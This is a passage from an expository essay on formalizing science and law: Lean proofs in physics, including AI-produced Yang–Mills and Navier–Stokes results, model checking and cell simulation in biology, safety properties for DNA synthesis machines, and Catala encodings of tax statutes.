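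The original release assumed three mathematical results without proof. One was Minlos' theorem, which guarantees that a suitable formula describes a probability distribution over fields. The group and other Lean users later proved these results or found ways to avoid them, so the proof now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. Coding assistants helped, but experts chose the definitions and the mathematical strategy. However, the particles of a free field never affect one another, so the theory describes no collisions or forces.

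### Errors and missing conditions

Formalizing a derivation forces people to write down every condition it needs. In *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover* (2024), Bobbin and colleagues formalized two classic theories of how gas molecules stick to a solid surface. They had to include mathematical constraints that the original papers had not reported.

One of the theories, published by Brunauer, Emmett and Teller in 1938, lets molecules pile up in layers, and it shows how such constraints arise. Let s₀ be the bare area and sᵢ the area covered by exactly i layers. The theory gives sᵢ = C·xⁱ·s₀, where C is a constant and x rises with the pressure of the gas. The amount of gas on the surface, measured in full single layers, is

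Σ i·sᵢ / Σ sᵢ = Cx / ((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx))

Both sums run over infinitely many layers and are finite only if x is less than 1. The formula on the right still gives a number for x = 2, but that number is meaningless. At x = 1 the gas condenses into a liquid. A chemist would know that x must stay below 1, but a proof in Lean has to state this condition.

Some of the corrections affect research results. Krippendorf and colleagues report that a widely cited 2006 paper gave a faulty stability condition for the two-Higgs-doublet model, an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. The condition is meant to ensure that the energy has a lowest value, but it misses some edge cases and is insufficient in a marginal one. In quantum information theory, researchers had already found a gap in the proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. Formalization confirmed the repaired proof and revealed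 further minor imprecisions.

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues had AI agents formalize a theorem about what a verifier can learn by questioning parties who share quantum entanglement. The agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision. The work corrected side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof and slightly improved the main theorem.

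All these corrections are mathematical. Lean would also accept proofs based on a force law with the wrong constant.

### Tests of AI models on physics

*Lean4Physics* (2025) introduced LeanPhysBench, a test of how well AI models prove physics statements in Lean. It has 200 statements from university textbooks and physics competitions. Of these, 104 are at college level, 62 are easier competition problems and 34 are hard ones. People wrote the statements in Lean beforehand, and the model has to supply the proofs. In the original tests Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35%, and the best of the specialized mathematical provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 16%. Giving models a small library of units and basic physical theorems raised their scores by 11.75% on average. (This library is called PhysLib, but it is separate from the community's Physlib.)

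Those scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju and colleagues made from unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. The problems require answers in ordinary scientific language, so the result does not measure skill in Lean, but it suggests that a lack of physics knowledge is probably no longer the obstacle.

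LeanPhysBench also leaves out writing the definitions and statements, which Krippendorf and colleagues consider the harder part of the work for AI. A model may define a narrower object than intended or add an assumption that makes the proof easier, and the proof will still pass every automatic check.

### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

This problem came up in October 2026 with a far more important theorem. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists have used it very successfully, but 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that they relied on well-tested approximations and computer simulations. Nobody had shown that an exact quantum theory exists for these methods to approximate.

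*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A solution must show that Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime for every symmetry group in a certain large class, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's models proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the fields that carry the force but no matter, and produced a proof in Lean.

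OpenAI gave the material to David Gross, a Nobel laureate known for work on Yang–Mills theory, who formed a committee with four other physicists. They published their assessment in a series of statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). On 3 November the committee was checking that the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later it put the proof on GitHub, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

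A computer had checked that the proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not quite, because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work on which the construction relies.

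A theorem that some theory satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory would be too weak to single out Yang–Mills, because the free field satisfies them too. The first formula for the largest number in a list had the same fault. Any reader can spot it in that formula, but five specialists needed several weeks to spot it in the Yang–Mills case.

Most formal proofs by AI will not get that much attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post advises readers to run certain tests on AI-generated code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

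The mass gap remains open. *lgt*, a Lean project, proves a mass gap for a simplified version in which a grid of separate points replaces continuous space. The proof requires the force to be strong at the scale of the grid. Recovering continuous space in four dimensions requires an ever finer grid, but Yang–Mills forces become weaker at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. The proof's requirement therefore fails before the grid becomes fine enough. The existence proof also does not cover quarks or electrons, which any theory of ordinary matter needs.

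### From colliding particles to fluids

A theory of elementary fields is of little use for specifying a pump or a wing unless someone can connect it to the equations that engineers use. Hilbert's sixth problem already asked for one such connection, from atoms to continuous matter. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma published it for an idealized gas in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), as a conventional written proof. In three dimensions the argument goes as follows:

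1. Put N hard spheres of diameter ε in a box and let them move by Newton's laws, bouncing off one another without losing energy. The box has no walls, and a sphere that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side.
2. Let N grow and ε shrink while N·ε² stays fixed, so that each sphere keeps colliding at about the same rate. The share of spheres with a given position and velocity then follows the Boltzmann equation, a law about statistics that no longer mentions individual spheres.
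3. Let the collision rate grow without limit. The average density, velocity and temperature of the gas then follow the equations of fluid motion.

Mathematicians already knew a good deal about step 3. Oscar Lanford's 1975 proof of step 2 held only for a fraction of the average time between collisions. The Boltzmann equation treats two spheres about to collide as independent, but spheres linked by earlier collisions, directly or through other spheres, are not. Deng, Hani and Ma showed that collisions between such spheres make a negligible difference for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution.

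The derivation relies on severe idealizations. It treats molecules as hard spheres, but real molecules are not hard spheres and attract one another at a distance. It also requires the starting positions to be almost independent and the gas to become infinitely thin. N·ε² stays fixed as ε shrinks to zero, so N·ε³, which is proportional to the share of the box that the spheres fill, goes to zero. The corresponding value is roughly 0.001 for air at room temperature and 0.7 for water. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide to air but does not cover water. Engineers use the same fluid equations for both, and they trust them for water because experiments support them.

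### A theorem about fluids that no fluid obeys

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid that has viscosity (internal friction) and cannot be compressed. For a fluid of density 1,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid. The second is the condition that the fluid is incompressible, meaning that as much flows into any region as flows out.

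Another Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that it does not, because a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Producing and checking the Lean version took a further 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, according to a post that month by the mathematician Terence Tao.

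No real fluid can reach infinite speed, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* points out. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, and water moving at a comparable speed is noticeably compressed, so ∇·u = 0 is no longer a good approximation. The equations also treat the fluid as continuous, although water consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres across. A flow whose speed grows to infinity must therefore leave the range in which the equations describe water. Caltech's *Pushing the boundaries of fluid equations* compares this to a driving simulation in which a car goes from 50 to 60 miles per hour and then to infinity, which anyone watching would take as a fault in the simulation.

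Physicists had made a similar point about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* quotes a researcher who says that viscosity becomes important at the very smallest scales, so a blow-up in the Euler equations does not settle whether Navier–Stokes represents the real world. Now that Navier–Stokes has blow-ups too, we have to consider what it leaves out, namely compression and molecules. The derivation by Deng, Hani and Ma does not help with this, because it holds only while the fluid equations have a smooth solution.

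In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, the Navier–Stokes equations belong in W. The blow-up proofs leave them just as useful for designing aircraft, but mean that an engineer cannot assume speeds stay bounded in every flow that starts smooth. The engineer would have to prove a bound for the particular flows that matter, and even that proof would apply to the real fluid only within the range of speeds and sizes where measurements support the equations. Proofs about vehicles use much simpler equations of motion, which avoids most of the difficulty.

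### Whether the known laws are a complete rule set

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants critical infrastructure to come with proofs of safety, argues that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are completely known. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Carroll combines the standard theory of particles with Einstein's theory of gravity into a "Core Theory", and argues that it covers everything in ordinary experience. The theory applies away from black holes and the early universe, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. On this view, physicists would already have noticed any unknown force strong enough to affect everyday matter.

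Critics object that nobody can calculate what the Core Theory implies for most everyday events, so nobody would know if turbulence or some manufacturing process conflicted with it. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and at each level they take many of the numbers from measurement. One critic imagines a highly educated person who knows all of quantum field theory but has no experience of water, and doubts that this person, if asked how water freezes under pressure, would arrive at ice VII, a form of ice that exists only at high pressure.

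Defenders reply that physicists know how the levels connect and what each approximation leaves out. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton quite well from the theory of quarks. An oxygen nucleus, with 16 protons and neutrons, is far beyond such a calculation, so physicists switch to a simpler theory of nuclei, and from there to one of atoms and electrons. One defender cites density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of materials, as evidence that researchers do not secretly adjust their results to fit experiments. For decades it underestimated the band gap, which determines how a semiconductor conducts, and everyone in the field knew it. This is good evidence of honesty, but it also means that designers who needed the right band gap had to measure it during those decades.

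The two sides are partly answering different questions. Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level of nature within a limited range, which is compatible with needing separate models and measurements at every other level. Formal specification also needs a complete set of exact definitions, which the Core Theory does not yet have. Mathematicians rigorously constructed pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions only in October 2026, and that theory contains none of the matter that makes up water or steel.

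Omohundro points out that one can often prove how a system will behave without simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a spring, where the force is −kx at distance x from rest. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its velocity. The rate of change of E is v(ma + kx), where a is the acceleration, and this is zero because ma = −kx. So E never changes, and x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. For a real spring, though, someone has to measure k, friction slowly removes energy, and the force stops following −kx if the spring stretches too far.

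Under Omohundro's plan for bridges, engineers would put their design rules, equations and tables of material properties into Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge would have to prove that the design follows them. The figures in the tables would be domain assumptions. The evidence for the strength of steel, for example, would still come from testing samples, and nobody would have to derive it from quantum field theory.

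## Formal models of living systems

Biology has few general equations like those physicists have put into Lean. Biologists know a great many facts about particular genes, cells and organisms, and most of their general rules have exceptions. Anyone formalizing biology therefore has to decide which part to write down.

### Woodger's axioms

Gawne (2015) describes Joseph Henry Woodger as an experimental embryologist who gave up laboratory work to study the structure of biological theories. According to Cain, in *Joseph Henry Woodger (1894-1981) Papers at University College London (UCL)*, Woodger became fascinated in the early 1930s with Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Woodger's book *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* (1937) applies the same kind of logic to cell theory, embryology and genetics, starting from undefined terms such as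 "is a part of" and "is before in time". The logician Alfred Tarski contributed an appendix.

One of Woodger's ideas was the hierarchy. In simplified form, a family of cells is a hierarchy under division if

1. one cell, the founder, has no parent in the family,
2. every other cell has exactly one parent, and
3. a finite number of divisions leads from the founder to any other cell.

It follows that no cell is its own ancestor. If one were, tracing its ancestry back would go round a loop for ever, because each cell has at most one parent. But by condition 3, tracing back must lead to the founder, which has no parent, so no such loop can exist.

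No embryologist had ever doubted this. The conditions also fail at fertilization, when two cells fuse into one, so a logician has to treat it separately. Evolving Thoughts' *The ontology of biology 2* gives similar reasons for the book's small influence, saying that even logicians found it difficult and that the axioms came after the fact, with no clear benefit to biological theory. In *Woodger on Genetics* (1975), the philosopher Michael Ruse critically evaluated Woodger's treatment of heredity and concluded that the claims for the value of formal logic there were misplaced. Nicholson and Gawne say that one of the usual charges against Woodger is that biologists and philosophers disparaged or ignored his work.

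Woodger showed that logic can express a good deal of biology, but accepting his axioms gave biologists no new reason to expect one laboratory result over another.

### Models that run

The formal methods biologists adopted describe how one particular system changes over time. In *Executable cell biology*, Fisher and Henzinger (2007) distinguish mathematical models from computational ones. A mathematical model uses equations to relate quantities, such as a protein's concentration and the rate at which the cell makes it. A computational model is a program that prescribes what happens next in each situation. It can be useful even when nobody has measured the rates, because it needs only statements such as "this protein switches that gene on".

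The oldest computational models are Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman introduced around 1970. Each gene or protein is either on (1) or off (0). In a common version, a gene turns on if more of its activators than its inhibitors are on, and turns off if fewer are. A network of n genes has 2ⁿ states, and the rules determine which states can follow which. One network for the division of budding yeast has 11 proteins and 2,048 states. Fisher and Henzinger reproduce a diagram of these states in which the normal sequence of division ends in a stable resting state, where the cell waits for a signal to divide again. Even after a small disturbance, the network soon reaches that state. The model ignores all intermediate levels of a protein.

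Petri nets can represent amounts. A place in the net stands for a substance, tokens in the place stand for its molecules, and a reaction removes tokens from some places and adds them to others.

Counting molecules becomes impractical when each molecule has many forms. Cells often attach phosphate groups to particular sites on a protein, which can change what the protein does. A protein with 10 such sites has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. An ordinary list of reactions needs 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 entries just for attaching phosphates, one for each site and each arrangement of the other nine. In Kappa, a language for rule-based models, 10 rules can be enough, each specifying one site and leaving the others open. Anyone who writes such a rule assumes that the other sites don't affect the reaction, an assumption that only biochemistry can confirm.

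Modellers exchange their work in the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML). An SBML file typically lists the substances in a model, the compartments that contain them, the reactions between them and a formula for the rate of each reaction. Groups with different software can then run the same model. A valid file can still contain a rate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand because of a bad measurement.

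Once a model has exact rules, a computer can also check it. In model checking, software explores every state the model can reach and every change between states to determine whether a property holds in all runs. If it does not, the software returns a run that violates the property, called a counterexample. Fisher and Henzinger explain how biologists can test a hypothesis this way. If a laboratory result never occurs in the model, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. If the model allows an outcome that nobody has observed, either the model is too permissive or nobody has done enough experiments.

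### Two genes that switch each other off

A very small Boolean network shows how much can depend on one modelling choice. Genes A and B each switch the other off. Write x for the state of A and y for the state of B. The rules are

next x = ¬y

next y = ¬x

There are four states, written xy. The rules do not specify whether the two genes change at the same time, and changing them together gives a different model from changing them one at a time.

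| State now | Next state if both genes update at once | Next state if one gene updates at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 10 or 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 or 10 |

Consider the property that the cell always settles. In temporal logic it reads

◇□(state = 01) ∨ ◇□(state = 10)

or in words, the cell eventually stays in 01 for ever or eventually stays in 10 for ever. Suppose both genes update at once and start in 00. Neither gene is holding the other off, so both come on. In 11 each switches the other off, and the cell is back in 00. A model checker returns this loop as a counterexample, and the property is false. If one gene updates at a time, whichever moves first from 00 comes on and then holds the other off. From 11, whichever moves first goes off and the other stays on. Every run reaches 01 or 10 after at most one update and remains there, so the property is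 true.

A modeller can also allow both possibilities at each step. The property is then false again, because one permitted run updates both genes together every time. The weaker property that the cell can settle from any state still holds.

A proof assistant would accept each of these results, since each is correct for its own model. *Boolean Models of Biosurfactants Production in Pseudomonas fluorescens* follows the biologist René Thomas's argument for making one update at a time. Proteins appear and disappear after variable delays, and two delays are unlikely to be exactly equal. Endless alternation would need such a tie at every step. Published models differ on this point, and not always for biological reasons. *A Boolean Model of the Proliferative Role of the lncRNA XIST*, on lung cancer, updates genes separately for realism. *A Network Model to Explore the Effect of the Micro-environment*,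 on the growth of blood vessels, updates everything at once because the alternative takes too long to compute. It justifies this by noting that the work does not examine cycles or races between genes, the questions that the choice of update method affects most.

Thomas's argument is about real cells, so the evidence has to come from cells. In 2000 Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a pair of mutually repressing genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. A temporary signal could switch the cells from one state to the other, and they stayed switched after the signal ended. This is evidence that 01 and 10 are stable, as they are in both models. To choose between the models, an experimenter has to start cells in 00 or 11 and follow each cell individually. An average over many cells would not be enough, because each gene would be on in half the population whether half the cells settled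 in 01 and half in 10, or the cells kept alternating between 00 and 11 out of step with one another.

### A checked model and a laboratory test

In *Predictive Modeling of Signaling Crosstalk during C. elegans Vulval Development* (2007), Fisher, Piterman and colleagues used model checking on a real system and then tested their findings. *C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. Its vulva grows from a row of six cells, each with three possible fates. In normal worms the pattern of fates is always 3-3-2-1-2-3.

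According to biologists' existing explanation, a nearby "anchor cell" sends out a signal, which the closest of the six cells receives most strongly. That cell takes fate 1, then sends a second signal to its two neighbours, which blocks fate 1 in them and gives them fate 2. The other three cells receive too little of either signal and take fate 3.

In the model, each of the six cells runs a copy of the same small program. The anchor cell's signal can be high, medium, low or off, and the other variables also take only a few values. Fisher and colleagues let the cells update in any order as long as none falls too far behind, because real cells do not update in unison but also do not stop for an arbitrarily long time while their neighbours carry on. Allowing these different orders gives the model about 10³⁶ possible runs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10¹⁹ years.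 But the runs pass through only about 92,000 different states, which a model checker can examine.

Fisher and colleagues checked the model on 24 combinations of mutations, each with and without the anchor cell, for a total of 48 conditions. Other researchers had published laboratory results for 22 of these, and the model at first matched the main pattern in 21. The exception was a double mutation in which the worm's outer cells take fate 1 or fate 2, whereas in the model all six cells always took fate 2. The group then added a link by which the pathway for fate 1 also suppresses the genes that block it, and the model matched all 22. Because they added the link to fit known data, the improved match is not evidence for it, and they describe the link as a conjecture.

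The laboratory test concerned a different finding. In 44 of the 48 conditions, every run ended in the same pattern, and the four exceptions all involved the loss of a gene called *lin-15*. Model checking showed that the instability came from timing. In normal worms, the anchor cell's signal takes effect first in the closest cell, which sends its sideways signal before its neighbours can commit to fate 1. Without *lin-15*, all six cells receive a strong signal at about the same time, and small differences in timing determine which cell blocks which.

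In normal worms, the pathway for fate 1 should therefore become active before the one for fate 2, and in worms without working *lin-15* this order should no longer hold. To test these predictions, the group bred worms in which markers for the two fates glow in different colours. They observed 10 to 12 normal worms at each of several times between 22 and 28 hours into development. In all but one, the marker for fate 1 rose before the marker for fate 2. Outer cells showed both markers at once in 12 of 22 mutant worms and none of 21 normal ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such experiments.

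The result for the cells next to the central one was less clear. Both markers appeared in those cells in 21 of 22 mutants, but they also appeared in 12 of 21 normal worms, although the fate 1 marker was weak in the normal worms. Because the mutants develop slowly, the group had to judge their age by anatomy rather than by elapsed time. Earlier experiments had also suggested that the signals act in sequence. Even so, the model checker had identified a specific order of events that the observations could have contradicted, and for the most part they did not. Woodger's axioms never led to such a test.

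In *Simulation-based model checking approach to cell fate specification*, Li, Nagasaki and colleagues (2009) also modelled the same six cells, but included continuous quantities, which they considered more appropriate for biology. Stephen Oliver, a Cambridge biologist, notes in Laursen's *Biological logic* that many biologists remain sceptical of modelling in general.

### Simulating a whole cell

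The worm model leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a cell. Other researchers have tried to model all of it in the simplest cells they can find. They usually model JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing genes from a natural one until little remained beyond what the cell needs to grow and divide. It has 493 genes on a single loop of DNA and is less than half a micrometre across.

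Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built two versions of a model of this cell. Both use differential equations for metabolism and treat events involving genes as random. The spatial version also tracks the positions of large molecules. It has more than 7,200 reactions, and molecules have to drift into each other before they can react. The group used it to simulate only the first 20 minutes of the lives of eight cells, which took 8 to 10 hours of computing per cell. The other version treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture, which takes much less computing, and covers a whole cell cycle of about 100 minutes. Of 207 cells simulated this way, 174 remained healthy. The other 33 ran out of a molecule they needed for taking up and breaking down sugar.

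Biological knowledge was incomplete even for this cell. Of its 452 protein-coding genes, 87 had no clear function. The group took most of the reaction rates from related organisms and estimated the starting amounts of many small molecules by scaling figures for *E. coli*.

In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues published a spatial model of the complete cell cycle, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, which simulates the cell as it grows, copies its DNA and divides in two. Simulating DNA replication had slowed the program so much that the group gave it its own graphics processor. They ran 50 simulations, each taking four to six days on two processors (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). The length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes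 (Yates, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). The model also reproduced other measurements, such as how long the cell's messenger RNA lasts.

Part of this agreement comes from fitting, because the group used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grows and repeatedly refined the model against experiments. The model does not follow individual atoms and still lacks some interactions between molecules. Other researchers already build on it. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* takes its timetable for growth and DNA copying from the average of the 50 runs.

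A simulation of this kind is a world model, but running it cannot prove what happens in every possible run. If a dangerous event has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.06. So after 50 runs without the event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens in fewer than about 6% of runs, and this limit applies to the model, not the bacterium. The model of the worm's six cells is far cruder, but its checker covered all 10³⁶ runs. At present, biologists who want a result about every run have to accept a much simpler model.

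### What a DNA synthesis machine could guarantee

This trade-off matters for a safety problem that comes up often in debates about formal verification. A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA to order from a sequence on a computer. Such machines are useful in research and medicine, but somebody might also use one to make a dangerous pathogen. Let made(s) mean that the machine makes the sequence s, and let L be a list of forbidden sequences. Here are two properties that one might want:

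List property: ∀s. made(s) → s ∉ L

Harm property: ∀s. made(s) → ¬harmful(s)

The list property is exact because L is a finite list of strings of letters, and a program can compare each order with it. Proving the property for a physical machine also requires domain assumptions, such as that the machine makes only what its software orders and that nobody has replaced the software.

Whether a piece of DNA is harmful depends on the host, the dose and what people do with it, but the harm property omits these variables. Some viruses infect bacteria but not humans. Companies use the gene for human insulin to make a drug that keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose of that drug can kill. A formal specification would need something like harmful(s, host, dose, use), a world model that covers all hosts, doses and uses, and a definition of harm.

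Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will be able to prove AI systems safe in the near term. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, he wrote, one would have to simulate the virus and the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. He cited a 2022 model as the state of the art; it simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. The starting data would also be missing, he wrote, since a map of about one-millionth of a human brain had taken Google researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

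The simulations have since gone from covering 20 minutes of the cell's life to a full life cycle, but this hardly affects the argument, because they still model a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, and a human cell has around 20,000 genes for proteins alone. A better answer to Dickson is that a safety argument may not need so much detail. Engineers who verify pacemakers and insulin pumps, for example, use simple models of heart rhythm or blood sugar. For an unfamiliar virus, though, nobody knows in advance which details are safe to leave out.

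Defenders replied that Dickson had attacked the wrong property. One quoted the example of machines that provably cannot synthesize "certain pathogens", which is the list property. The example comes from a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. Omohundro himself said that he had something much simpler in mind than predicting the effects of DNA. A machine might refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that had judged it safe. With signed(s) for "s carries a valid signature", this property is

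∀s. made(s) → signed(s)

It is as exact as the list property and more cautious, since the machine refuses whatever nobody has approved.

The reply is right about these examples, and Dickson's argument does not count against them. But others had really made the broader claim he criticized. Tegmark and Omohundro had also written of AI that would design only molecules "provably safe for humans", and David Dalrymple and colleagues had separately proposed keeping the risk of harmful applications below a stated bound. Both are versions of the harm property, so his objection applies to them.

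Some defenders also noted that a guarantee can limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. Dickson answered that even a guarantee limiting the chance of making a dangerous pathogen to 1% would be of little interest, because a single failure could be so serious. He also suspected that a weak guarantee would need almost as detailed a model as a strong one.

Under the signature scheme, experts still have to judge from experiments and past experience which sequences are safe. A proof could show that the machine follows their decisions, but if they sign a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid.

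## Tax and benefit law written as programs

Tax and benefit law ought to be easier to formalize than biology, because people wrote the rules, most of them concern dates and amounts of money, and a legislature can settle a disputed term by defining it. Many governments already use computers to calculate tax bills and benefit payments, so somebody has to turn the statutes into programs. A mistake in the translation can affect every household the rule applies to.

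### Allen and the British Nationality Act

Layman Allen, an American legal scholar, proposed in 1957 that lawyers use symbolic logic when they draft statutes. Some ambiguities come from the way clauses fit together and have nothing to do with the meaning of individual words. Take an invented rule that people may claim a benefit if they are resident and over 65 or disabled. With R for resident, O for over 65 and D for disabled, this could mean either

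R ∧ (O ∨ D)

or

(R ∧ O) ∨ D

A disabled person of 40 who lives abroad can claim only under the second reading. Anyone who writes the rule in logic has to choose between the readings when placing the brackets. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, note that Allen also worked out a truth table by hand to prove two sections of the US tax code equivalent. But brackets don't help with cases the lawmakers never considered. Allen thought courts would have to keep filling such gaps, and that they should.

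In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language in which users write rules and ask what follows from them. One of the Act's main rules becomes, roughly, "x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act came into force and a parent of x was then a British citizen or settled in the UK".

The group acknowledged that negation was a major limitation. Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false. If nobody has entered information about a child's parents, the program concludes that they were not settled in the UK, whereas an official would ask. The Act also contains a presumption that is awkward to express in ordinary logic, where a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. A newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a citizen or settled person unless somebody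 shows otherwise. If the parents turn up and prove to be tourists, officials have to withdraw that conclusion.

The Act also requires applicants for naturalization to be of good character. It does not define good character, so a program has to rely on its user to decide whether an applicant meets this requirement.

### Default rules in Catala

A section of tax law typically starts with a general rule and continues with exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. Sarah Lawsky, a professor of tax law, argued that default logic suits this style of drafting. A rule in default logic, written a : b / c, means that if a holds and b is consistent with everything known, one may conclude c. A later variant, prioritized default logic, also ranks the rules in case several apply at once.

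Merigoux and colleagues built a programming language on this idea and named it Catala, after Pierre Catala, a French law professor who created an early database of court cases. A Catala file contains the full text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it. Lawyers helped choose the language's keywords, and a lawyer and a programmer are supposed to write the code together. In French administrations, by contrast, lawyers usually explain the statute in a prose document and programmers work from that, often without looking at the statute.

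The code is divided into units called scopes, which resemble functions in other languages. A scope takes some values and computes others from them. One scope can call another with different values, which is useful because statutes often refer to hypothetical calculations, such as the amount two spouses would each receive if they were not married. Definitions can appear in any order, as they do in statutes. The compiler sorts them and rejects circular ones.

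Catala's central construction is the default expression

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c : v⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule and v is the value it gives. The program evaluates it as follows:

1. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with a conflict error.
2. If exactly one applies, the result is the value of that exception, and the program ignores c and v.
3. If none applies and c is true, the result is v.
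4. If none applies and c is false, the result is empty, meaning that this rule has nothing to contribute.

Each exception can itself be a default expression with its own exceptions, so the definitions of a value form a tree. Prioritized default logic also allows priorities that depend on the case. Merigoux and colleagues at first included such priorities, but dropped them when none of the US and French statutes they examined needed them.

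Under the 2021 definition, the program stops with a conflict error when two exceptions both apply, even if they would give the same amount. Merigoux and colleagues regard a conflict as a sign of either a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law, and the error message gives the location of each definition involved. However, the error appears only when someone runs the program on a case to which both exceptions apply. If the test cases include no such household, the conflict goes unnoticed until the program processes a real one.

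### A $300,000 gain on a home

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people sell their home without paying tax on all of the profit. A lawyer who worked with the Catala group considered it one of the hardest sections in the code. The seller must have owned the property, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. The exclusion is normally limited to $250,000. For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit is $500,000 if

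- at least one spouse meets the ownership requirement,
- both meet the use requirement, and
- neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years.

A couple that fails this test gets the sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried, and each spouse counts as an owner for as long as either owned the property. A surviving spouse who has not remarried keeps the $500,000 limit for two years after the death if the couple met the conditions just before it.

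The table applies these rules to a gain of $300,000, assuming that nobody has recently used the exclusion for another home.

| Seller | Limit | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single person who owned and lived in the home for three years | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Couple; one spouse owned it and both lived there for three years | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple; one spouse owned it, but only one lived there long enough | $250,000 + $0 | $50,000 |
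| Surviving spouse of a qualifying couple, selling one year after the death | $500,000 | $0 |

Slightly simplified, the Catala code for the first two rows is

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Here "paragraph A" is the paragraph with the three conditions for couples. As a default expression, with A for "paragraph A applies", this becomes

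⟨ ⟨ | A : $500,000⟩ | true : $250,000⟩

For the single seller, A is false, so the inner expression is empty and the outer one gives $250,000. For the qualifying couple, the inner expression gives $500,000, which replaces the general rule's $250,000. If the programmer left out the word "exception", both definitions would have equal rank, and the program would still work for single people but stop with a conflict error for every qualifying couple. The third row of the table requires a second pass, in which the program calculates a limit for each spouse as if unmarried and adds the two.

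Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to formalize about 15% of section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code. They had not yet formalized later paragraphs, such as one that gives a partial exclusion to some people who have to move for work. They estimated that a small team could formalize the whole Code in a few years. That seems optimistic given the pace so far, although section 121 is harder than most.

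### Readings that the text leaves open

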